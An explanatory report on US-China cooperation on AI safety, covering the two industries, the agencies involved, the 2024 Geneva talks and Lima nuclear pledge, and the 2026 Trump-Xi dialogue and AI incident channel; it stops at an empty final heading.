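# US-China cooperation on AI safety and the influence of business on it

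## The two countries' AI industries and how policy is made in each

The United States and China have the world's two most capable artificial intelligence (AI) industries. Their companies compete for customers, and their governments compete for the economic and military advantages AI may bring. Both governments also have reasons to prevent AI accidents and to keep criminals away from the most powerful systems. AI safety cooperation means joint or coordinated steps to prevent accidents, loss of control or misuse involving AI. It differs from cooperation to make AI more capable, which the US government has tried for years to restrict. The two can overlap, because a good method for testing whether a model can write a computer virus may also help someone build a model that can.

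Official contact on AI increased in 2026. During President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In Washington in September, they established the dialogue and promised an incident channel, a direct line for each government to warn the other of a serious AI incident. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, while China's State Council, or cabinet, calls them the China-US AI Dialogue. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" instead, though researchers normally reserve that term for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability.

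Companies have a large stake in these talks. US chipmakers want Chinese customers, Chinese technology groups pay lobbyists in Washington, and developers in both countries would have to follow any rules on testing or release. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, attended both the May and September summits, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

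### How far apart the industries are

The leading American developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep their best models closed, meaning customers use them over the internet without getting a copy. Chinese developers more often release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) so anyone can download and run the models. Comparisons of the two industries therefore tend to focus on how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed frontier model (one of the most capable models at the time).

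*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

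On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, led the open-weight models with 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, was 130 days behind at its release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, which put China about three months ahead of the United States in open-weight models.

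Most other measures show a wider gap. On the index kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. This difference is a reason for caution about the shorter estimates, since developers can tune a model, on purpose or by accident, to questions already online.

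A comparison from a single date can also mislead. When Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, ahead of three leading American models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). It also cost half as much to use as Opus. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Newer American models probably explain much of the change, though Artificial Analysis also revises the index's tests between versions.

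All these comparisons leave out models that developers have built but not released. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Open-weight rankings also leave out the closed models that some Chinese companies sell. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the future of the gap as a question of economics more than of ability, because revenue pays for the next round of investment, and is sceptical that China is bound to catch up.

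A lag of three to ten months is short for safety policy. If only American companies accepted a limit on what they release, a developer outside US jurisdiction could offer a model of similar ability for download within a year. The short lag also adds to American fear of losing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Less than two weeks later, he proposed a joint alert system to Chinese officials.

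### Accidents, misuse and military escalation

In these talks, "risk" covers dangers that call for different remedies. They include accidents, in which an AI system does harm that nobody intended, and loss of control, in which its operators can no longer correct or stop it. The usual defences are testing before release and human supervision. Each government could pursue these on its own, but each has an interest in the other being careful, because a runaway system or a failure in widely used software could spread to other countries.

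Misuse by third parties means that criminals, terrorists or other outsiders use a working model to cause harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a case from October 2026. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. A company that runs a closed model can cut off a customer who tries this, but a developer cannot cut off people who run a model from publicly released weights.

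Military escalation is the danger that AI, even if it is not malicious, draws the two states into a conflict or speeds one up. A text published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing describes how one side could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack when the two powers already distrust each other. A warning line reduces that danger only if the receiving government believes the message.

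Both governments have publicly raised misuse of AI as a concern and spoken of keeping humans in control. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) that Xi called for joint prevention of "misuse and abuse" and insisted that AI stay under human control. On the American side, Bessent spoke in May of a "protocol" to keep advanced models from hackers and criminal groups, according to Dawat Media 24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*. In November, he said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported.

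The agreed wording is less specific than these speeches. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin on the September agreement, refers only to exchanging views on "AI-related risks and benefits" and to a channel for "AI-related incidents". Neither government defined an incident in those announcements, so the officials who run the dialogue will have to decide which dangers it covers.

The United States and China have mostly handled military escalation separately from their AI talks. Xi and President Joe Biden made a statement on AI and nuclear weapons in November 2024. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists this memorandum separately from the AI dialogue. Bessent came closest to linking the two subjects when he said the AI talks should "prevent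 a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Chinese and American officials share a vocabulary but disagree about whether to keep guarding against each other. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". Read plainly, that is an objection to US technology restrictions as well as a call for safety talks. American officials want to discuss shared dangers while continuing to guard against China. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the September proposal did not include chip export controls.

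### Who decides in Washington

The president sets US policy on AI and China and can overrule federal departments. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, handles the scientific side. Before the September talks, he met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a gathering of G20 ministers in North Carolina. Both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies there, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

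The National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy, ran the earlier AI talks jointly with the State Department, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes. In 2026 the Treasury took the leading public role. Days before the September talks, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Treasury Secretary Bessent was willing to discuss "shared risks", and Bessent proposed the alert system to the Chinese side. He also negotiates with Beijing over tariffs, farm purchases and market access. This gives AI safety a sponsor whom the president listens to, but it also puts the subject alongside commercial demands that either government might use as leverage.

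The Commerce Department holds the most powerful tools. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, which require a licence to supply listed goods, software or services to certain countries or companies. These controls have covered advanced AI chips since 2022. The bureau also maintains the Entity List of foreign organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence. It added Zhipu, the Beijing company that develops GLM, to the list in January 2025.

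Commerce also runs the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI tests models, including Chinese ones, and works with developers on standards, but it cannot itself license or ban a model. Its staff would be well suited to exchanging testing methods with China, but their published 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek also compared Chinese models unfavourably with American ones, so the centre also serves US competition with China.

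Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to keep the Chinese military companies list. This names firms that the department says aid China's military. Being listed damages a firm's reputation and closes off Pentagon business but, unlike being on the Entity List, does not by itself stop American suppliers from selling to the firm. Since 30 June 2026, American companies have also been barred from Pentagon contracts if their lobbyists also work for a listed firm.

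Congress writes the laws behind all these powers, funds the agencies and can order the president to tighten controls. It often does so through the annual defence bill, which lawmakers seldom let fail. A company that wants to change US policy on China can therefore approach several parts of the government. An official who favours cooperation in one department may face a colleague in another whose job is to oppose it.

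### Who decides in Beijing

In China the Communist Party leadership makes the main decisions, and government bodies carry them out. Xi leads both the party and the state, and the party's central commissions coordinate ministries on subjects such as science and cyberspace. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites remarks by Xi and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang among its evidence that China's leaders take AI risk seriously. MIRI, a California group, campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for encouraging signs. Such speeches still matter, because lower-level officials take their direction from them.

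China's foreign ministry handles the diplomacy and led the country's delegation in the first AI talks. Geopolitechs lists the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) as supporting agencies. According to Geopolitechs, China treated AI talks as one way to steady the relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, whereas the American side saw a specialised channel for managing security risks. A dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could therefore interrupt the AI talks even if nothing had gone wrong in AI.

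The Ministry of Commerce takes part in the trade talks and runs China's own export controls, including those on rare earths, which are metals that electronics manufacturers need. Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the talks for China and is Bessent's usual counterpart. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees industrial policy and technical standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, decides whether companies may offer AI services to the Chinese public.

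China has no exact equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in Paris in February 2025, is a network of universities, laboratories and state-linked research institutes that represents China in exchanges with foreign AI safety institutes. Foreign scientists can discuss testing with its members, but it is not a regulator, and only the party or the ministries could make a promise that binds Chinese companies.

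### Official and unofficial talks

Official talks between government delegations are known as Track 1. Unofficial talks among scholars, former officials and company staff are known as Track 2, or Track 1.5 when serving officials also attend. The unofficial channels are older than the current AI dialogue. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's CISS, dates the centre's Track 2 series on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, to October 2019. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), a broader Track 1.5 dialogue held in Beijing in August 2026 also covered AI, and the American participants included the Asia Society, a New York organisation. People in unofficial talks cannot commit their governments, but they can try out ideas that a delegation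 could not yet put forward.

### Chinese companies and their state

The distinction between business and state is harder to draw for a Chinese company. Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot are private businesses that compete hard with one another, but the state can influence them in several ways. Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate, and the party's constitution calls for one wherever three or more members work. In state-owned enterprises, the party committee has a formal say in major decisions. In private firms, its role varies from organising study sessions to keeping management in touch with officials.

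Regulators also control access to the market. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms before offering the service to the public. State funds invest in chipmakers and AI developers, and state bodies have taken stakes of about 1%, which can carry a board seat, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. The central government also guides key technologies through a series of broad documents, including the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, according to National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026).

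American arguments rely most heavily on Chinese laws that require people and companies to assist the state. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police and security agencies seek data for national security purposes. Officials also have informal means of influencing companies. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after its founder Jack Ma publicly criticised them. The following April, they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position.

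US officials conclude that they cannot assume a Chinese company speaks for itself. When a company opposes a chip rule or promises to test its models, officials may suspect that it is repeating a government position, or that it could not keep the promise if the government objected.

The companies reply that they are commercial businesses with private and often foreign shareholders, and that the party members they employ do not run them. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, told Congress in 2023 that its parent ByteDance was not an agent of China or any other country. Huawei, the telecoms and chip company, has relied on a legal opinion that Chinese law gives the authorities no power to make manufacturers install backdoors in their equipment. Defenders of the companies add that the intelligence law limits cooperation to what is "in accordance with law".

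Both accounts can be true of the same firm. A company may set its own prices, products and lobbying aims for years and still be unable to refuse an order that the party considers important. The reply is more convincing about day-to-day independence than about the ability to refuse such orders, because Chinese courts offer little protection against the security services. American companies also face legal demands and political pressure. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations notes that the US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel and put a levy on sales of one class of Nvidia chips to China. But an American company can fight its government in open court, as Apple did in 2016 when it resisted an order to help the FBI unlock an iPhone.

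A company's independence from its government also affects what its lobbyists must disclose. The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) requires paid lobbyists to report to Congress their clients, their fees and the subjects they lobby on. The stricter Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work for foreign interests to register with the Justice Department and give details of their contacts and activities. Lobbyists for a foreign company can generally register under the LDA instead, but not if a foreign government is the principal beneficiary of their work.

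## The Geneva talks of 2024 and the pledge on nuclear weapons

The first official US-China talks on AI consisted of one meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks at a summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House, the two leaders wanted to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks". Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) announced the talks without stating their purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one.

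In private, Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, also appeared convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that he thought their conviction was real but their urgency was "considerably lower than ours".

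### The meeting in Geneva

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. He brought officials from the main government bodies that deal with AI and from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

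The governments published separate summaries the next day and announced no agreement. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) said the Americans had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". It gave no examples, but Geopolitechs' *A few thoughts on the first Sino*, a Chinese analyst's commentary from the time, took the phrase to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese foreign ministry called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and reported taking "a stern stance" on US restrictions, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino*.

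Both summaries were otherwise polite. The Geopolitechs analyst called the meeting "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", considered it a success that the two sides had met calmly at all, and expected a second round.

Accounts given two years later are much harsher. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Ryan Hass, director of the Brookings Institution's China centre, called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). *MAD problem* (2026), an article on AI diplomacy, cites people familiar with the talks who said the Chinese refused to discuss safety at all until Washington lifted its chip controls.

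The claim of a flat refusal is probably overstated, because both governments reported in 2024 that they had exchanged views on AI risks and how to manage them. The later accounts also come mostly from Americans, some of whom had to explain why the meeting failed.

### Why no second round followed

The two governments intended to meet again. Sullivan and Wang held talks near Beijing in late August 2024, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) recorded an agreement to hold a second round on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) referred only to "next steps" on several subjects, including AI safety. Neither government announced a date, and the second round had not taken place when Biden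 left office in January 2025.

American writers most often blame the choice of delegates. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the United States sent technical experts who wanted to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, says much the same in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*.

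The contrast is less stark in the list of participants. China sent officials from the bodies that write and enforce its AI rules, and the two Americans in charge were policy officials. The bigger difference was that Beijing chose the department that manages relations with the United States to lead its delegation, rather than its arms control department, which negotiates on global AI governance. That choice may well have produced a bad meeting, but a government can change its delegation for the next one. China also agreed to a second round three months after Geneva, when the mismatch was already clear to everyone who had attended.

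Chips were a harder problem. Singer reports that in 2024 Washington rejected "chips for safety", the idea of easing export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. Sullivan said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". China hoped to get the controls lifted and Washington had ruled that out, so both had little to gain from a second meeting.

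Still, Beijing did not insist that the controls be lifted before it would cooperate. It agreed to more talks in August while the controls were in force. In November, Xi complained to Biden about them and endorsed a statement on nuclear weapons at the same meeting.

The US election limited the time available, as the Geneva talks took place less than six months before the vote. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that month that a new Trump administration might suspend the talks. Chinese officials had reason to wait because they did not know whom they would be dealing with in January. The election does not fully explain the delay over the summer, though, since Biden and Xi agreed on nuclear weapons after Trump had already won.

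The election does explain why nobody revived the talks in early 2025. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue them, but that its members "didn't seem particularly interested". Together, the chip dispute and the change of president seem to explain the lapse in talks better than the choice of delegates does. The dispute gave neither government a reason to schedule another meeting quickly, and then Biden's term ended. The August summaries do not show which side was slower to propose a date.

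### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point about nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged this the most significant result of a process with otherwise modest outcomes.

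The pledge is narrower than some descriptions of it. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the pledge covers only the decision to use a weapon. Command and control also includes the satellites, radars and software that detect a launch, assess it and pass the result to leaders. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a strike in response, neither country would have broken the pledge, because a human would have made the decision.

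The Lima wording does not mention the actions critical to informing the president's decision or carrying it out. The Pentagon had already promised to keep a human involved in both in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

The pledge also includes no way for either side to verify that the other is keeping it. Verification would be difficult because inspectors can't check who makes a decision the way they can count missiles, and no nuclear power will readily show a rival the software in its command system.

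Only the second sentence covers conventional weapons, and it calls for prudence without prohibiting anything. The pledge therefore doesn't cover drones that select their own targets or AI-run cyber operations, though Trump and Xi returned to the subject of military decisions in a 2026 statement. McGuire doubts that the nuclear commitment can be extended. He calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one" because he sees no other military capability for which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

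On the day of the statement, Sullivan defended it to reporters as the first time the two countries had said this together, adding that "you need to start somewhere" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). He described a longer-term danger of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and did not claim that anyone was about to give a machine control of nuclear weapons.

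Some evidence suggests that Beijing had changed its position. Two months earlier, at an international conference in Seoul, it had declined to endorse a text on military AI that also dealt with human control of nuclear weapons. When a reporter asked what had changed, Sullivan would not speak for China and said only that the agreement had not existed at Woodside and now did. Beijing may have changed its mind about the substance, or it may have preferred a short statement directly with Washington to a longer one drafted by a group of other countries.

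Sceptics can answer that the statement required nothing of either government. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that each government already favoured the restraint for its own reasons, and that the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. They consider this a strength and recommend it as a model, since neither side had to trust the other. McGuire calls the pledge sensible but thinks it is a poor guide to harder agreements. Those would probably limit China's AI development, which Beijing is far less likely to accept.

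The statement does very little to limit behaviour, but it has more value as a precedent, at least among people who have negotiated with China. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports a survey in which Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former American officials to rate twelve possible topics for AI talks. They gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. Kimmel drew this tiny sample from professional contacts, and the officials may have rated nuclear risk highly simply because an agreement on it already existed.

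### Whether to talk at all

In July 2026, after the US and China had agreed to new talks but announced few details, former US officials argued that the talks were in their country's own interest. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu said talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including what has worked and what has failed. In her view, a government that stays away would not get the chance to understand its rival's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

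This case for talking holds even if China is insincere or breaks its promises. Geneva gives it modest support, because the Americans learned there that their counterparts cared more about chips than about loss of control. But Chu's reasoning could also discourage the Chinese from talking. According to *MAD problem*, some in China already suspect that sharing safety data is a ruse to obtain their technical secrets, and an American who speaks of exploiting weaknesses will confirm that suspicion. A September 2026 column in the Jewish World Review made a gentler version of the argument, in which each side learns enough about the other's fears to keep suspicion in check.

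Information can flow the other way too. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that an AI channel would probably involve "intellectual property theft". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, points out in *MAD problem* that data used to monitor safety is hard to separate from data useful for building better models. Singer proposes restricting what delegates may share. They could compare ways of organising red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave, without revealing the prompts that extract sensitive data or the specialist biology knowledge that goes into a model. Singer also wants the government to consult American developers, who know best what would give too much away.

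Critics also worry that Beijing would gain respectability without changing anything. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, considers China's stated concern about AI safety a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad". Kimmel accepts that either government might want talks in order to look like a "responsible power" or to stall binding rules, but argues that some threats, such as terrorists using AI to build biological weapons, endanger both countries whatever the negotiators' motives.

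There is little evidence that the Geneva talks slowed US policy. The United States made no concession on chips, and it tightened its export controls again in December 2024, about two weeks after the Lima meeting. A longer negotiation with more at stake might put more pressure on US officials to hold off on new controls.

McGuire expects little from talks while China believes it can catch up. In this account, Beijing uses safety meetings to seek technology and will accept limits only when it fears American AI more than it fears falling behind. McGuire would therefore tighten chip controls until the US lead grew from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, while keeping open a dialogue confined to safety. McGuire cites the Cold War as a precedent, writing that US-Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both sides into agreeing on a hotline and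 a partial test ban.

A wider gap could easily have the opposite effect. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a technologically superior power, partly because of the "unequal treaties" forced on China in the nineteenth century. If so, pressure that increased American leverage would also make any American offer look more like a trap. MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid this problem by replacing bargaining with regular exchanges of testing methods between technical experts, in which neither government would owe the other anything. Each side would have less to steal and fewer terms to stall over, but both could ignore what they learned.

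By 2026 the Chinese side had more to contribute to such an exchange. Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that an Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to Anthropic's. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company withheld it from the public. In May, Sullivan, who had thought Beijing was in no great hurry in 2024, said its urgency had "gone up".

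## The three Trump-Xi meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they discussed AI each time. Over those six months, the two governments first agreed in general terms to talk, then agreed on a named dialogue and promised an incident channel. According to the American side, they also reached an understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions. The two governments published very few details.

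### An agreement to talk, in Beijing

Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the first account of the AI discussions on 14 May, while Trump was still in Beijing. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he described the planned protocol against misuse. Bessent also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead of China, and said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because of the US lead.

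The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Two days after it came out, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026).

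Guo described a broader subject than Bessent, who had spoken of keeping dangerous models from criminals. Guo wanted the two countries to promote the "development and governance" of AI. Washington's export controls exist to slow China's AI development, so a dialogue that covered development would give Chinese officials an opening to raise those controls, as they had in Geneva.

In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, gives another explanation for Beijing's interest. Chinese officials at first treated Anthropic's Mythos as American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving its telecom networks and logistics systems exposed. Lee thinks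 this worry gave Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication, though Beijing also hopes to use AI agents to leap ahead.

Lee's explanation fits the timing better than Bessent's. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when Chinese delegates in Geneva showed little interest in extreme risks. Mythos, which was new in the spring of 2026, made the danger specific. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the forum, argues that Washington should go beyond talks and consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of such models.

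### From New York to Washington

Neither president prepared the public for a safety agreement over the summer. On 20 August, Trump boasted that the United States was "way ahead of number two" in AI, according to The Morung Express' *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). Both governments also rejected warnings about AI from American researchers and executives. Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, while Chinese state-backed media called similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "fearmongering" to help the United States win it, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

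ICAS (2026), a Washington institute that studies US-China relations, wrote on 4 September that it expected a bilateral AI working group to meet in the first half of the month. The session that the two governments announced came slightly later, as part of trade talks between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. China's Ministry of Commerce counted these talks as the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. The ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

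The ministry listed the trade topics, including tariff cuts and the two boards, but gave no details about the AI discussion. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Bessent had concentrated on creating the incident channel, which would explain why it was ready for the presidents to announce five days later.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. At his meeting with Trump on the 24th, he proposed that the two countries continue the dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". The White House published the results late on the 25th in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own text on the 26th. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both governments' statements on AI.

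| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
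| Incidents | Agreement to set up a bilateral channel for SI incidents | Agreement to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The sentences match so closely that officials almost certainly negotiated them. This is progress from Geneva, where each government wrote its own summary and used it to complain about the other.

The two governments did not settle on a name for the technology, however. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported this as a joint decision, but the State Council kept writing "AI". Trump objects to the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound "fake", according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean the same technology.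 It could cause trouble if their officials have to define an "SI incident" in writing, because researchers would take the term to exclude all existing systems.

The White House text says "by" November and the Chinese text says "in" November, so an October meeting would have kept the promise only under the White House wording. Both texts also use the vague word "exchange". *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Xinhua, 2026) refers to the "next round", which suggests a meeting of delegations like the one in New York. The Korea Times thought the White House was probably referring to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen.

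Both governments left a great deal out of these passages:

- who would lead the dialogue, and how often it would meet after November
- what counts as an incident
- any commitment by either country to test models, restrict their release or slow their development
- the protocol against criminals and other non-state groups that Bessent had described in May
- export controls, China's main complaint in 2024

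The omission of export controls favoured Washington, which had wanted to keep them out of the safety talks. China's concession was limited because its negotiators could still raise chips elsewhere in the trade consultations.

The rest of each announcement shows what that government wanted its own public to notice. The White House promoted Chinese purchases of American coal and said work continued on US concerns about shortages of rare earths. Xinhua's summary of the Chinese release mentions neither, but it notes that the two countries were allies in the Second World War and adds the planned memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

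### China's explanation of the deal

On 28 September a foreign reporter asked Guo whether the new mechanism meant that China was changing its position on AI. China had long argued for worldwide cooperation, with ethical rules and guarantees of human control, while the United States preferred narrow arrangements on safety and warnings between particular countries. The mechanism seemed closer to the American idea. Guo replied that China had always wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was also willing to talk to the United States, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a report from the Chinese service of Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

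Guo did not say whether the position had changed. But the reporter had a point, because a two-country dialogue about risks, with a warning line, is much closer to what American officials had sought than to a UN-led system. China can pursue both, and the bilateral talks do little to weaken its position at the UN.

Chinese commentators still hoped the agreement would lead to wider cooperation. Qianlong's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary published on a Beijing news site, welcomed a "new regular platform" for managing risks and suggested that the two countries work together on assessing risks and handling sudden dangers. It also complained that mutual suspicion and technology barriers raise the cost of innovation. This complaint applies Xi's argument from May, that the two countries should stop guarding against each other, to the new dialogue.

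In *中美建立AI对话机制意义深远* (2026), a column in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Chen Changhua counts 16 American and 9 Chinese models among the 27 that Artificial Analysis rates most intelligent, and concludes that no meaningful standard for regulating AI can work without both countries. Chen argues that neither government will slow down alone, even if both grow anxious about AI. This is a good reason to hold talks, but the September agreement is far from solving the problem, because exchanging views gives neither country any assurance about what the other will do.

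### Bessent's speech on testing

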